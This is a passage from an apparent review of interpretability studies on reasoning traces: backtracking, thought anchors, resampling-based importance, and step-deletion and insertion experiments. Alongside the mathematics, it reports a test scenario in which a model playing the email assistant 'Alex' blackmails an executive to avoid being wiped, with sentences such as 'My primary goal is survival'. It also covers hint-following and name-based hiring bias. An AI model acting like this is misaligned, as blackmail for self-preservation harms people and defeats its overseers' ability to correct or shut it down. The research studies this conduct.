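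The 2% figure makes correction look rarer than it is, because most first answers are right and leave nothing to correct. A fairer estimate comes from an early-stopping test by Kang and colleagues, in which Qwen3-8B solves 84.7% of the problems with its full traces and 80.9% when a small detector stops it at the first candidate answer. The later text therefore repairs a net fifth or so of the 19.1% of cases that would otherwise end wrong. This may be a slight overestimate, since the detector can stop the model at a number that isn't really an answer.

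A model that has reached the right answer usually keeps it while rechecking. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) samples four continuations from each of 379 points at which a small distilled model already has the right answer to a mathematics problem. All four continuations keep the answer at 348 of these points, and continuing lowers accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average.

This stability is a problem when the model is wrong. In Li and colleagues' puzzles, a redundant recheck reverses the earlier verdict less than 5% of the time. Those verdicts are unreliable, since the model's checks catch fewer than a third of the derivations that the puzzle's state doesn't permit.

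### Does a second attempt start afresh?

Agreement between two attempts is good evidence for an answer if the attempts are independent, but much weaker evidence if the second relies on the first. The high rate of confirmation is consistent with both possibilities, so it can't show whether the second attempts are independent.

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took correct written solutions to AIME competition problems, removed the sentences that state the answer outright, and placed the rest at the start of a new trace. They left the remaining mentions of the answer correct in one version and changed them by 1 or 10 in the other. The models then had to continue from the word "Alternatively", which invites a different approach.

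DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer 94.8% of the time with the correct opening and 28.5% of the time with the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. The altered number would have had little effect if the models had solved the problem again from scratch, so these continuations clearly depended on what came before "Alternatively".

The output lengths are consistent with this. After the altered opening, the DeepSeek model wrote only about 1,100 tokens, which is short for an AIME problem. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,100 and lost roughly half as many percentage points. Perhaps a model that reworks more of the problem depends less on its earlier answer, but two models are too few to establish that.

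In ordinary traces, Liao and colleagues treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step and had the model answer at that point. When this early answer was wrong, final accuracy was 40% lower on average than when it was right. Part of the gap exists because hard questions make both answers more likely to be wrong, but a gap of 33% to 43% remained among questions of similar difficulty.

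Planted solutions may exaggerate the effect. Eight models lost at most 11.4% on a benchmark that Liao and colleagues built from faulty first steps. A nearly complete solution with one wrong number is probably harder to doubt than a faulty opening.

If this reading is right, the second attempt often reuses the first answer itself, so eight repetitions of an answer don't count as eight separate pieces of evidence. This is still largely consistent with the modular picture, because an answer is a single result carried forward, however strongly it influences later steps.

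### Do abandoned branches still have an influence?

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* tests whether abandoned branches can be left out by deleting them from wrong traces on mathematics competition problems, 80 by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by GPT-oss-120B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked where the first and last failed branches begin. A branch counts as failed if the model abandoned it, whether or not its steps were wrong.

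The experiment cuts off everything after the branch and has the model continue eight times from each of three versions: one that keeps the branch, one that removes it, and one that replaces it with a short summary. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Summary instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
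| DeepSeek-R1, last branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch raises accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. The summary gives most of this gain in three of the four rows, but less than a fifth of it for GPT-oss's first branch. It does not do better than removing the branch in any of the four rows, even though a note about a failed attempt might have helped by keeping the model from trying the same thing again.

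However, all 240 traces ended in a wrong answer. A longer piece of such a trace contains more of whatever made it fail, so deleting an equally long stretch of ordinary reasoning might also help. The three versions don't include that comparison. The sample also leaves out successful traces, where a failed branch might be useful because it rules something out.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* also samples 64 attempts per problem and picks the one with the smallest share of failed steps, which raises accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5% to 13% over a random pick. The paper counts this as causal evidence too, but choosing among traces doesn't change what happened inside them. The result shows that the share of failed steps is a good predictor of correctness, but the deletions are better evidence of influence.

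All of this is consistent with the finding by Lee and colleagues that most errors have no textual path to the final answer. Those paths record only premises, and a failed branch can make a method more likely to come up again without supplying a premise. A failed branch can also consist largely of correct steps. So it is quite possible for a branch to make a right answer less likely even if the answer uses nothing from it.

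Li and colleagues also record cases in which Qwen3-8B derives new results directly from a hypothesis it has already rejected. In the large majority of these cases, the model had abandoned the hypothesis and not reopened it. Compared with traces of the same length on the same task, traces with such steps have 1.4 times the odds of running out of tokens but lower odds of ending in a wrong answer.

The model also abandons branches that could still have succeeded. Depending on the task, it returns to between a fifth and seven tenths of these, and much less often to branches it has explicitly rejected. In the median case, it spends 20.8% of the trace's tokens elsewhere before any return. To resume a branch, the model needs the state in which it left it, which may be far back in the trace. A note of carried results that lists only the current line of work would omit that state. In these puzzles,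 a slightly longer note would solve this problem, provided that whoever writes it recognises which abandoned branches are still worth keeping.

### What sets off a return

Several groups have searched a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces at each token, for what triggers backtracking. They average the activations around backtracking sentences and subtract the average over the text in general. The result is a steering vector, a direction they can add to the activations while the model writes. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) applies such vectors to distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on 50 new tasks. Adding the backtracking vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

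In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They found that the most effective vector for inducing backtracking comes from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking starts, usually near the beginning of the previous sentence. Some sign of the backtracking is therefore present before the model writes "Wait". They also computed a vector from the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, which had no reasoning training. That vector made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack.

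This direction is active in much of the text where no backtracking follows, and some backtracking happens without it, so Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several triggers. They measured backtracking by the share of words such as "wait" and "hmm" in the text, so their measure also counts checks that change nothing.

Cheng and colleagues connect the trigger for backtracking to confidence. After each proposed answer, they add a sentence prompting the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and compute a direction from the difference between high and low ratings. Subtracting this direction right after a proposal raises the probability that the next word is "Wait" or a similar word by 0.36 to 0.42, while adding it lowers the probability by 0.22 to 0.34. If they keep adding it after a proposal in the middle of a trace, the model makes 4.18 fewer further proposals on average and writes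 about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy. A direction based on whether the model stops or continues can also control backtracking, but it barely changes the model's stated confidence.

If low confidence is enough to make a model go back, the model may not have found an error in any particular earlier step. This would explain why so many returns end in the same answer. The confidence signal could depend on the last few sentences or on the whole trace, and steering changes the signal without showing which.

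The Game of 24 provides some evidence for a short-range trigger. Li and colleagues trained classifiers to predict when Qwen3-8B would make unhelpful moves, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For redundant rechecks, a classifier given only the types of the preceding steps and the position in the trace scored 0.81, and one given the full state of the solution scored 0.83. The full state helped more in predicting when the model would abandon a viable branch (0.91 against 0.81), mainly because it included whether the model had verified its current result. The state was less informative on the other two tasks, so these results may not hold far beyond arithmetic puzzles.

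### What training strengthens

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) identifies verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backward from the goal as four behaviours that help a model improve through reinforcement learning. A small amount of fine-tuning on examples of these led to significant gains, even in models that initially lacked the behaviours. Verification and backtracking mattered most on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The small amount of fine-tuning needed fits Ward and colleagues' finding that the base model already contains a usable direction.

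More reflection doesn't necessarily lead to better correction. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In one, the accuracy of the first candidate answer rose by 4.6 percentage points, while the contribution of later reflections rose by only 0.3. In the other, the increases were 7.7 and 0.1.

They also fine-tuned two smaller models on traces cut off at the first through sixth candidate answers, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Training on the longest traces instead of the shortest improved accuracy by 4.05 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers. In another test, they varied from 0% to 100% the share of training traces that contain a successful correction. The chance that a wrong candidate led directly to a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no clear trend.

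*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports more favourable results on recovery. Among MATH-500 traces with at least one detected failure, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of cases, compared with 17.8% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. On the logic benchmark LogiQA2, however, the ordinary models recovered more often (24.5% against 11.1%).

The two sets of results are compatible if much of the recovery happens before the first answer. One analysis counts a mistake that the model catches mid-calculation as a failure followed by recovery, while the other counts it as part of a correct first try. Training would then mainly strengthen local verification, which reuses only the last few steps. Kang and colleagues divide the trace at the first answer, which can't confirm this, because a model that makes fewer mistakes to begin with would show the same improvement.

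## Which sentences change where the reasoning ends up?

Most returns to earlier work leave the answer unchanged, but sentence 13 of the bits trace is an exception. Over sentences 6 to 12 the model became steadily less likely to reach the right answer, and its decision in sentence 13 to convert to decimal then sharply raised its chances. A reader couldn't tell this from the wording, since a trace is full of proposals to try something else and many of them change nothing. Bogdan and colleagues identified the sentence by rerunning the model from every point in the trace. They use the term "thought anchors" for sentences that have an outsized influence on the reasoning that follows.

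### How resampling scores a sentence

The main data are 20 traces from the 14-billion-parameter distilled model. Each of ten problems from the MATH collection has one trace that ends in a right answer and one that ends in a wrong answer. The traces average 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Bogdan and colleagues score each sentence as follows.

1. They keep everything before the sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times, each time to a final answer. The first new sentence of each rollout takes the place of the original.
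2. They take another 100 rollouts that start just after the sentence, so that it stays in the text. These also serve as the "without" rollouts for the next sentence, so each position in the trace needs only one batch.
3. They discard the rollouts from the first batch whose replacement means much the same as the original. A small language model converts both sentences into lists of numbers, and the cosine similarity of the lists (1 if they point in the same direction) measures how close the meanings are. A replacement counts as different if the similarity is below 0.8, the median for all such pairs in the data.
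4. They compute the KL divergence between the final answers of the remaining rollouts and those of the second batch.

The result is the counterfactual importance of the sentence. As a formula, it is

importance(S) = KL( p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ),

where S is the original sentence, T its replacement, A the final answer when S stays, and A′ the final answer when T takes its place. The sign ≉ means "differs in meaning from".

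The next table uses invented numbers for a sentence like number 13, in a problem where the model gives one of three answers.

| Rollouts | Number | End in 19 | End in 20 | End in 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence kept | 100 | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| Sentence replaced, similar meaning | 50 | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Sentence replaced, different meaning | 50 | 10 | 35 | 5 |

The counterfactual importance compares the third row with the first:

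0.20 · ln(0.20/0.80) + 0.70 · ln(0.70/0.16) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.04) ≈ −0.28 + 1.03 + 0.09 ≈ 0.85.

Without the filter, the comparison would use all 100 replacements, of which 50 lead to the answer 19, 43 to 20 and 7 to 18. The score would be only 0.23, because half the replacements restate the same conversion in different words, which hides the effect of the idea.

The filter may also remove rollouts that contain arithmetic errors. An embedding model of this kind may well give "16⁴ is 65,536" and "16⁴ is 65,546" a similarity far above 0.8, since the sentences share almost all their words. The procedure would then treat them as having the same meaning and discard the rollout with the error. Counterfactual importance would therefore miss much of the effect of getting the arithmetic wrong, though it would still measure the effect of replacing the sentence with a different statement.

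Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues had already applied resampling to single tokens in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). They looked for forking tokens, where choosing a different token leads to very different outcomes, and found many, including punctuation marks. A forking comma is hard to interpret. Perhaps a full stop in its place would have let the model begin a new sentence with "Wait", in which case the text after the punctuation mark would explain the different outcome. Alternatives are easier to describe for whole sentences, and the average trace here has about thirty times fewer sentences than tokens.

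### Forcing an answer on the spot

A method that takes less compute than resampling interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. The forced-answer importance of a sentence is how much these immediate answers change when the sentence is added. Computation sentences rank highest by this measure, whereas planning and uncertainty management sentences rank highest under resampling. Uncertainty management covers doubts and re-evaluations, including backtracking.

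Computation is the most common category, with 32.7% of the sentences, followed by recalled facts (20.1%), plans (15.5%) and uncertainty management (14.0%). The sentences that resampling singles out come from the last two categories, which together make up less than a third of the sentences. Certain attention heads also concentrate on plans and uncertainty management.

Sentence 13 shows why forcing and resampling give different results. In it, the model decides to convert the number but doesn't yet convert it. That decision doesn't help the model answer immediately, so forcing doesn't detect the sentence's effect. If the model can continue, it does the conversion and usually gets 19 bits. Resampling detects this effect because it measures which answer the model reaches when it continues, while forcing only measures whether the text so far already contains the answer.

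Forcing an immediate answer and letting a model continue also give different results when the reasoning contains another model's mistake. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models growing portions of a reasoning trace and records their immediate answers to multiple-choice questions, mostly outside mathematics. It tests Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and GPT-oss models with 20 and 120 billion. When the portion comes from a weaker model that was going wrong, the stronger models often repeat its wrong answer if they must answer immediately, but often backtrack successfully if they can continue. A wrong forced answer therefore doesn't show that the model was unable to recover from the mistake.

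Forcing is, however, the right tool for finding the point at which an answer is ready. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) track the model's probabilities for possible answers at the end of each step. In several families of reasoning models, they find a sharp transition from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer. It often takes a single step and comes well before the reasoning ends. Stopping there shortens the traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that most text after the first candidate answer only confirms it. But the step at which the answer becomes stable needn't be the step that made it likely. In the bits trace, the stable answer could hardly come before the decimal value at sentence 33, about twenty sentences after the decision that led to it.

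### Necessary steps that change nothing

A calculation can score low even when the answer depends on it. Sentence 22 works out that 16⁴ is 65,536, and the conversion can't succeed without that number. But the decision at sentence 13 had already determined that a sentence like this would follow, and by sentence 22 the model has written down the sum of powers of 16 it has to evaluate. If we replace sentence 22 with a remark about something else, the model will almost certainly work out 16⁴ a sentence or two later, because it can't evaluate the sum otherwise. The final answers hardly change, so sentence 22 scores close to zero.

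Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, describe an extreme case in which a strong model evaluates a logical expression made of "and", "or" and "not", and reaches the right answer from whichever step it restarts. Each step works out part of the expression and is logically necessary, but none changes the chance of success, because success was certain throughout. They argue that each step should score zero, since knowing the step doesn't help predict where the model will end up.

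Bogdan and colleagues call a step overdetermined when the sentences that replace it usually have the same meaning. Computation sentences are overdetermined more often than plans or expressions of uncertainty. When the model replaces a plan, the new sentence often belongs to a different category. The model could do more than one thing at that point, and its choice can affect the answer.

A list of thought anchors therefore doesn't show which results must be carried forward. Sentence 13 has the largest effect in the bits trace, but the steps after sentence 33 depend on little of it beyond the purpose of the calculation. The value 419,430 must be carried forward, although the sentences that compute it probably have little counterfactual importance. An anchor is more likely to show where a module starts than what the module passes on. Sentence 13's high score is thus compatible with the modular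 picture, and a note may still need to include a number that scores low.

Counterfactual importance also varies with a sentence's position. Restatements of the problem, which mostly come at the start, score fairly high, while self-checks tend to come in the second half and score lower. Statements of the final answer come about nine tenths of the way through and score lowest. This fits the observation that most late checks confirm an existing answer. However, late sentences also have less reasoning left to influence, so position may explain some of the difference between categories.

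### From one sentence to another

Resampling can also measure how one sentence affects a later one, which is closer to the question of how steps depend on one another. Using the same rollouts, Bogdan and colleagues calculate how often a rollout contains a sentence with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a later sentence in the original trace. They subtract the share for rollouts that resample the earlier sentence from the share for rollouts that keep it. A score of 0.39 means that keeping the earlier sentence makes a sentence similar to the later one 39 percentage points more likely.

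The trace about the 488-page book, in which the model compares the number of printed 4s and 8s, shows several kinds of influence:

- **A plan starts part of the work.** Sentence 12 proposes to count the 4s in the units place across all the pages. It raises the chance of sentence 16, "Starting with the 4's," by 0.39.
- **A result prompts doubt.** Sentence 63 gives the difference as 89. It makes the remark that this is quite large 0.24 more likely, and also raises the chance of five later checks and doubts by 0.16 to 0.28.
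- **A result suppresses a check.** Sentence 39 adds up the three counts of 4s to get 187. It makes a later recheck of the hundreds place 0.22 less likely.
- **A late check leads to the end.** Sentence 83 begins that recheck. It raises the chance of the final answer at sentence 90 by 0.41.

A graph of premises would not show the effect of sentence 39, because it can't show that one sentence kept another from being written. In this trace, the suppressed recheck would not have helped. The trace ends in a wrong answer, and a count by hand shows that the model missed one 4 in the units place (48 instead of 49). Its count of 89 for the hundreds place was already right. The doubt at sentence 64 was therefore justified, but the model checked the wrong place at sentence 83.

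If plans start subroutines, as sentence 12 does, a trace should look like a set of tasks started by a few decisions. Sentence 32 fits this pattern less well. It expresses doubt about whether the count fully included pages 440 to 449, and the same scores show that four earlier sentences influence it, with effects of 0.11, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10. All four are in the opening, between sentences 8 and 14, so a short note might still have conveyed what they contribute.

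An effect as small as 0.06 could be chance, because with 100 rollouts on each side, the standard error of a difference between two shares can be as high as 0.07. The published matrix for this trace also shows only the 32 sentences with the largest total scores, and the largest of many noisy scores tend to be overestimates. The effects of 0.3 or 0.4 are much less likely to be noise.

These are also total effects. Sentence 63 makes the decision to go through every step again (sentence 65) 0.17 more likely, but it also makes the intervening doubt more likely, and that doubt makes the decision 0.32 more likely. At least some of sentence 63's influence probably passes through the doubt. Across many traces, Bogdan and colleagues report that the pattern of links helps to predict how difficult a problem is and how sequential or diffuse the reasoning is in different subjects. A sequential pattern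 would fit the modular picture better, though a total effect can't establish it.

### Other models and subjects

Bogdan and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same ten problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Planning and uncertainty-management sentences again had more counterfactual importance than computation and fact-recall sentences. The second model has a different base from the first, but both learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, so they could share habits that other reasoning models lack.

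Du and colleagues provide a more independent test. They use Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 180 mathematics problems from six benchmarks, with ten attempts per problem. These models can write a long deliberation before the solution ("thinking mode") or just a shorter solution. Most of the data come from the shorter solutions, but the smallest model also ran in thinking mode on three of the benchmarks. A step is a block of text between blank lines, and the thinking traces typically have several hundred steps.

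The measure is the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. It is

advantage = (chance of reaching the original answer with the step) − (chance without it).

Unlike KL divergence, the advantage shows the direction of a shift and ignores shifts among answers that the trace never reaches. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changes the chance by more than 0.1 in either direction.

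Few steps change where the reasoning ends up. The share is about 2% in the smallest model's short solutions and lower still in thinking mode, so a thinking trace of 300 steps would have about six such steps at most. One geometry trace includes two checks that start with "Alternatively". At step 220, the model suggests that there may be an error in the setup but doesn't say where, and its chance of reaching its answer doesn't change. At step 305, it suggests that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. This leads it to find a wrong sign there and raises the chance from about 52% to 94%.

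The types of consequential step only partly match those in the first study. In correct thinking-mode traces, uncertainty management again ranks high, but so does computation. Three differences could explain this. A 1.7-billion-parameter model is more likely to make arithmetic mistakes, so getting a calculation right may really change its chance of answering correctly. The advantage is also calculated without filtering for similar meaning, so slips in a number count in full. And a block of text that is mostly calculation can include a decision that splitting the text into sentences would have separated. These results don't show which of the three matters most.

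By this measure, most successful thinking traces are likely to reach a correct answer from the start. In 61% of the thinking-mode responses, the chance of a correct answer was confidently above one half from the first step onwards, compared with 24% without thinking. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking helps mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". That conclusion seems too strong, because the chance at the first step takes into account the reasoning still to come. A high value shows only that the model can be relied on to carry out that reasoning. Similarly, a person who begins a long division is very likely to finish it correctly, but they still have to do the division to get the answer.

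Wrong answers in thinking mode usually develop more gradually. In 59% of the incorrect traces, the chance of ending in the final wrong answer rose without any single step contributing half of the increase, while in 24% one step did. Looking for one sentence that ruined the trace will therefore often fail. But a gradual rise may still come from a few separate jumps rather than small contributions from dozens of steps.

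Outside mathematics, the influence of individual steps can fall sharply when the prompt hints at an answer. Du and colleagues asked the smallest model, in thinking mode, to judge 100 everyday moral conflicts. Without a hint, 58% of the traces contained a consequential step. With a hint, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, so the hint had largely settled the outcome in advance. The original finding that plans matter more than computation comes only from mathematics problems, so it may not hold in other subjects.

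### How much the choice of problems matters

Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solves only some of the time, where forks are most likely. As expected, Du and colleagues find that responses to hard AIME problems almost always contain at least one consequential step, while responses to easier sets such as GSM8K contain fewer. The number of anchors in a trace therefore depends partly on how difficult the problem is for that particular model, and a stronger model could write a very similar trace with no anchors.

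A long stretch without anchors might be a module, meaning a self-contained calculation, or it might draw on twenty scattered earlier results that the model reliably finds and uses. Resampling would give low scores in both cases because the outcome is already settled.

### Noise and cost

Du and colleagues use 50 rollouts per step, which can reliably detect only large changes. In the least favourable case, a change between two neighbouring steps has to be about 0.28 to be detected 80% of the time. Detecting a change of 0.1 as reliably would take about 392 rollouts per step. By the same calculation, the 100 rollouts in the original study are enough to detect a change of about 0.20.

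Du and colleagues get around this by assuming that the probability of reaching the answer stays level for a while, then jumps. They fit this pattern to each trace and pool the rollouts along each level stretch, so a stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 rollouts. In simulations, the method almost never reports a consequential step in a trace where the probability stays level throughout. The assumption is only roughly right, since 11% to 15% of the fitted stretches show a drift, compared with the 5% expected by chance. When the probability rises evenly over five steps, the method usually attributes the rise to one of them. Their estimates suggest that such gradual rises occur in at most 13% of traces.

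KL divergence is also biased upwards in small samples, because it can't be negative and so chance differences between two batches always raise it. If only ten replacements survive the filter and there are five equally common answers, a sentence with no effect would score roughly 0.2 on average. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores based on fewer than ten different replacements are unreliable. Computation sentences have relatively few different replacements, so this bias should make them look more important than they are. They still score lower than plans, so the bias is unlikely to explain the ranking. The possibility that the method misses arithmetic slips is a more serious concern, because it would make computation sentences look less important than they are.

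These studies stay small because they take so much compute. One trace of 144 sentences takes 14,400 rollouts. If a rollout is on average half as long as the trace, that is about 30 million tokens, or 600 million for all 20 traces. The number of tokens grows with the square of the trace's length, since a longer trace has more starting points and more text to regenerate from each. A trace of 40,000 tokens would need nearly a hundred times as many as the 144-sentence trace. For this reason, Du and colleagues left out thinking traces of more than 600 steps, which removed the 19% of traces where it would be most useful to know whether the steps depend on one another.

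*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* presents AttriCoT, a method that measures how the parts of an existing trace affect the probability of later parts, without generating new text. The number of runs through the model grows only in proportion to the number of parts. On five datasets and four reasoning models, AttriCoT matched the models' behaviour better than alternative methods. It also revealed clear differences in structure between models and between subjects. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning models have very similar local patterns of premises, so the models may differ more in what influences a step than in what logically supports it. Because AttriCoT scores only existing text, it can't show which other route the model might have taken.

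### Can importance be read off without resampling?

Du and colleagues tested whether language models could replace this sampling by predicting from the text which steps are consequential. They scored the rankings on a scale where guessing gets about 0.02 and noise in the labels limits a perfect judge to between 0.5 and 0.64. The best judge without special training reached only about a ninth of the achievable score on familiar types of problem. Judges trained for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on incorrect responses but only 0.065 to 0.10 on correct ones. The higher scores may overstate their ability, since consequential steps in incorrect responses are often statements of a final answer, which are easy to spot. A judge that can identify the premises of a step, as in ReasoningFlow, may therefore still be unable to tell whether the step changed the outcome.

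*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (ICML 2026) trains probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict the importance scores from resampling. It reports that the probes identify important sentences reliably and use many orders of magnitude less compute than resampling. It argues that the scores must therefore reflect something real in the model's computation and aren't just a product of the measuring procedure.

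That conclusion needs one more check, because a probe could predict importance just by recognising plans, which tend to be more important than calculations. In the original study, a simple classifier used the activations to tell the eight sentence categories apart fairly well, with an average F1 of 0.71. Comparing plans only with other plans would show whether the probe can also distinguish the plans that matter from those that don't.

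Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, also predict a step's importance from activations, but they define importance differently. They count a step as important if the model can no longer reach the right answer once the step is dropped. Activations predict this better than the text does, even before the model has written the following steps, and different models largely agree on which steps are important. The two probe results don't directly confirm each other, because a calculation whose result appears nowhere else could be important in this sense and still score near zero under resampling.

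*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained a probe on rollouts to estimate a value for each step. In all five training runs, the probe's average error was larger than that of always predicting zero. Predicting zero would be hard to improve on if most steps barely change the outcome. But the probe was also worse than a simple length-based rule at finding the step where a trace failed, and it had no consistent advantage over a probe trained only on final outcomes.

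## What happens when a step is removed or altered?

Deleting a sentence and letting the model continue is the most direct way to test whether later steps need it. The answer often stays the same, which can happen for three reasons. The model may redo the deleted work, as it probably would by working out 16⁴ again if it lost sentence 22 of the bits trace. It may find the same information elsewhere, since a model that loses sentence 32 can still read the decimal value in sentence 33. Or the deleted step may never have mattered, as with the second check of the powers of 2 if the model would have answered 19 without it.

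Each of these cases can mislead someone reading a dependency graph. The link from sentence 22 to sentence 50 records a premise that the model can easily replace. The graph traces every use of 419,430 back to sentence 32, which wrongly suggests that deleting that sentence would do serious damage. But deleting sentences 32 and 33 one at a time would wrongly suggest that nothing needs the decimal value. The links around the second check describe a sound argument that may have had no effect on the answer.

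The basic tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023). One cuts the trace short and makes the model answer, and another corrupts a step to see whether the answer changes. Later studies have adapted these tests, partly to distinguish the three explanations.

### Keeping a deleted idea out

When a deleted idea reappears in the resampled text, *Thought Branches* deletes it again. The procedure removes a sentence, resamples from that point, and finds the new sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If their similarity is above the median, it removes the new sentence too and resamples from there. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds before its idea stops reappearing.

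A second measure, called counterfactual++ importance, gives the effect once the content is fully absent. It resembles ordinary counterfactual importance but uses only the rollouts in which nothing similar to the deleted sentence S appears at any later point:

importance++(S) = KL( p(A′ | no replacement or later sentence resembles S) ‖ p(A) ).

The main test is a decision task in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a consulting firm. The emails show that the firm is about to wipe Alex and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, the study takes 20 traces that end in blackmail and samples 100 rollouts per sentence.

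Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", are the easiest to remove. They disappear after roughly one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changes the outcome (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that form a plan affect it more. The ordinary measure scored all the sentence types fairly similarly, so allowing for repetition changes the ranking.

The high scores for plans need some caution because a rollout that never contains anything like a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the reason the plan is missing. Selecting such rollouts therefore partly selects the outcome. The same selection applies to self-preservation sentences, which still score close to zero, so their low score is more convincing. But this result concerns only the written sentences, and *Thought Branches* acknowledges that a model could represent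 a goal internally without its text showing it.

### Edits the model wouldn't have written

An experimenter can insert a sentence instead of deleting one. An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Off-policy edits include sentences written by hand, taken from another model, or taken from a different trace by the same model. *Thought Branches* makes on-policy edits by sampling many possible next sentences from the model and keeping those with the intended meaning.

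The inserted sentences express doubt, raise ethical questions, suggest alternatives, or otherwise prompt the model to reconsider. In the blackmail task and a related whistleblowing task, off-policy insertions mostly have very little effect on the outcome. On-policy insertions have much larger effects and sometimes eliminate the behaviour.

The study also classifies what happens within 128 characters on either side of each insertion. The table shows how often the model continued as if nothing had been inserted and how often it changed its plan. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the inserted sentence but did not change its plan.

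| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect / new plan | Whistleblowing: no effect / new plan | Mathematics: no effect / new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| Same model, other trace | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Other model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |

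In the decision tasks, the model ignores its own sentences less often than sentences from other sources. In mathematics, it ignores its own most often and handwritten ones least often, although its own still have the highest average effect on a five-point scale (3.84, against 3.49 to 3.59 for the others). *Thought Branches* suggests that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. The model may also ignore a doubt sampled from itself because it looks like the routine "wait" that the model often writes without acting on it.

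Even in the decision tasks, sampled sentences may work better than handwritten ones because they fit the argument, not only because they are plausible. A typical handwritten insertion is "Actually, I'm not sure about this", whereas one of the sampled ones, "However, that's speculative", responds to the idea just before it. A carefully written human sentence could fit the argument too. When an AI agent wrote insertions using the model's word probabilities, they were still less effective than resampling, so choosing likely words is probably not enough.

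If later steps barely change after a crude edit, that isn't good evidence that they ignore what came before. The evidence for this is much stronger for decisions than for mathematics.

### Influence spread over many sentences

An influence can also survive the deletion of any one sentence because no single sentence contains it. In another case study, *Thought Branches* gives DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B general-knowledge questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. It selects 40 questions where the hint raises the rate of the wrong answer it suggests by more than ten percentage points. For each question, it picks one trace that follows the hint without mentioning it. It then moves the first part of each trace to a prompt without the hint and samples 100 continuations.

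As more of the trace is moved to a prompt without the hint, the model gives the hinted answer more often. The increase is usually gradual, with no jump at any particular sentence. The hint continues to have an effect after its removal through a series of small choices about what to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, "Wait" appears 30% less often when there is a hint. Deleting one sentence of such a trace would reveal very little of this effect, and a graph of premises would have no node for the hint.

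In a third case study, Qwen3-8B is asked whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. The study groups similar sentences from 500 traces for each version of eight résumés and measures how the chance of a "yes" changes after each kind of sentence. The largest increase listed, 7.5 percentage points, follows reminders that the question is only whether to interview the candidate. The largest decrease, 5.9 points, follows sentences noting that he is bilingual. Differences of a point or two are harder to interpret, because even sentences that only name the candidate, which add nothing to the prompt, have effects ranging from −2.6 to +1.5 points.

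These small shifts seem to add up. Sentences that favour a "yes" also tend to differ in frequency between the versions with a Black woman's name and those with a White man's (a correlation of 0.25). On average, the sentences statistically account for 77.5% of the name's effect, though the relationship was significant for only five of the eight résumés. By contrast, "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a "no" 99% of the time but has almost no effect itself, because the earlier text has already determined the decision.

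### Recovering from a damaged step

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, test damage to mathematics, science and logic traces on a much larger scale. They take nine open-weight reasoning models and 1,157 problems that all of them had solved. They interrupt each model's own trace 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, make one of seven changes, and sample eight continuations. The next table describes the changes. Its last column gives the median change in the length of the trace, calculated from the published averages for the nine models.

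| Change | What it does | Median change in length |
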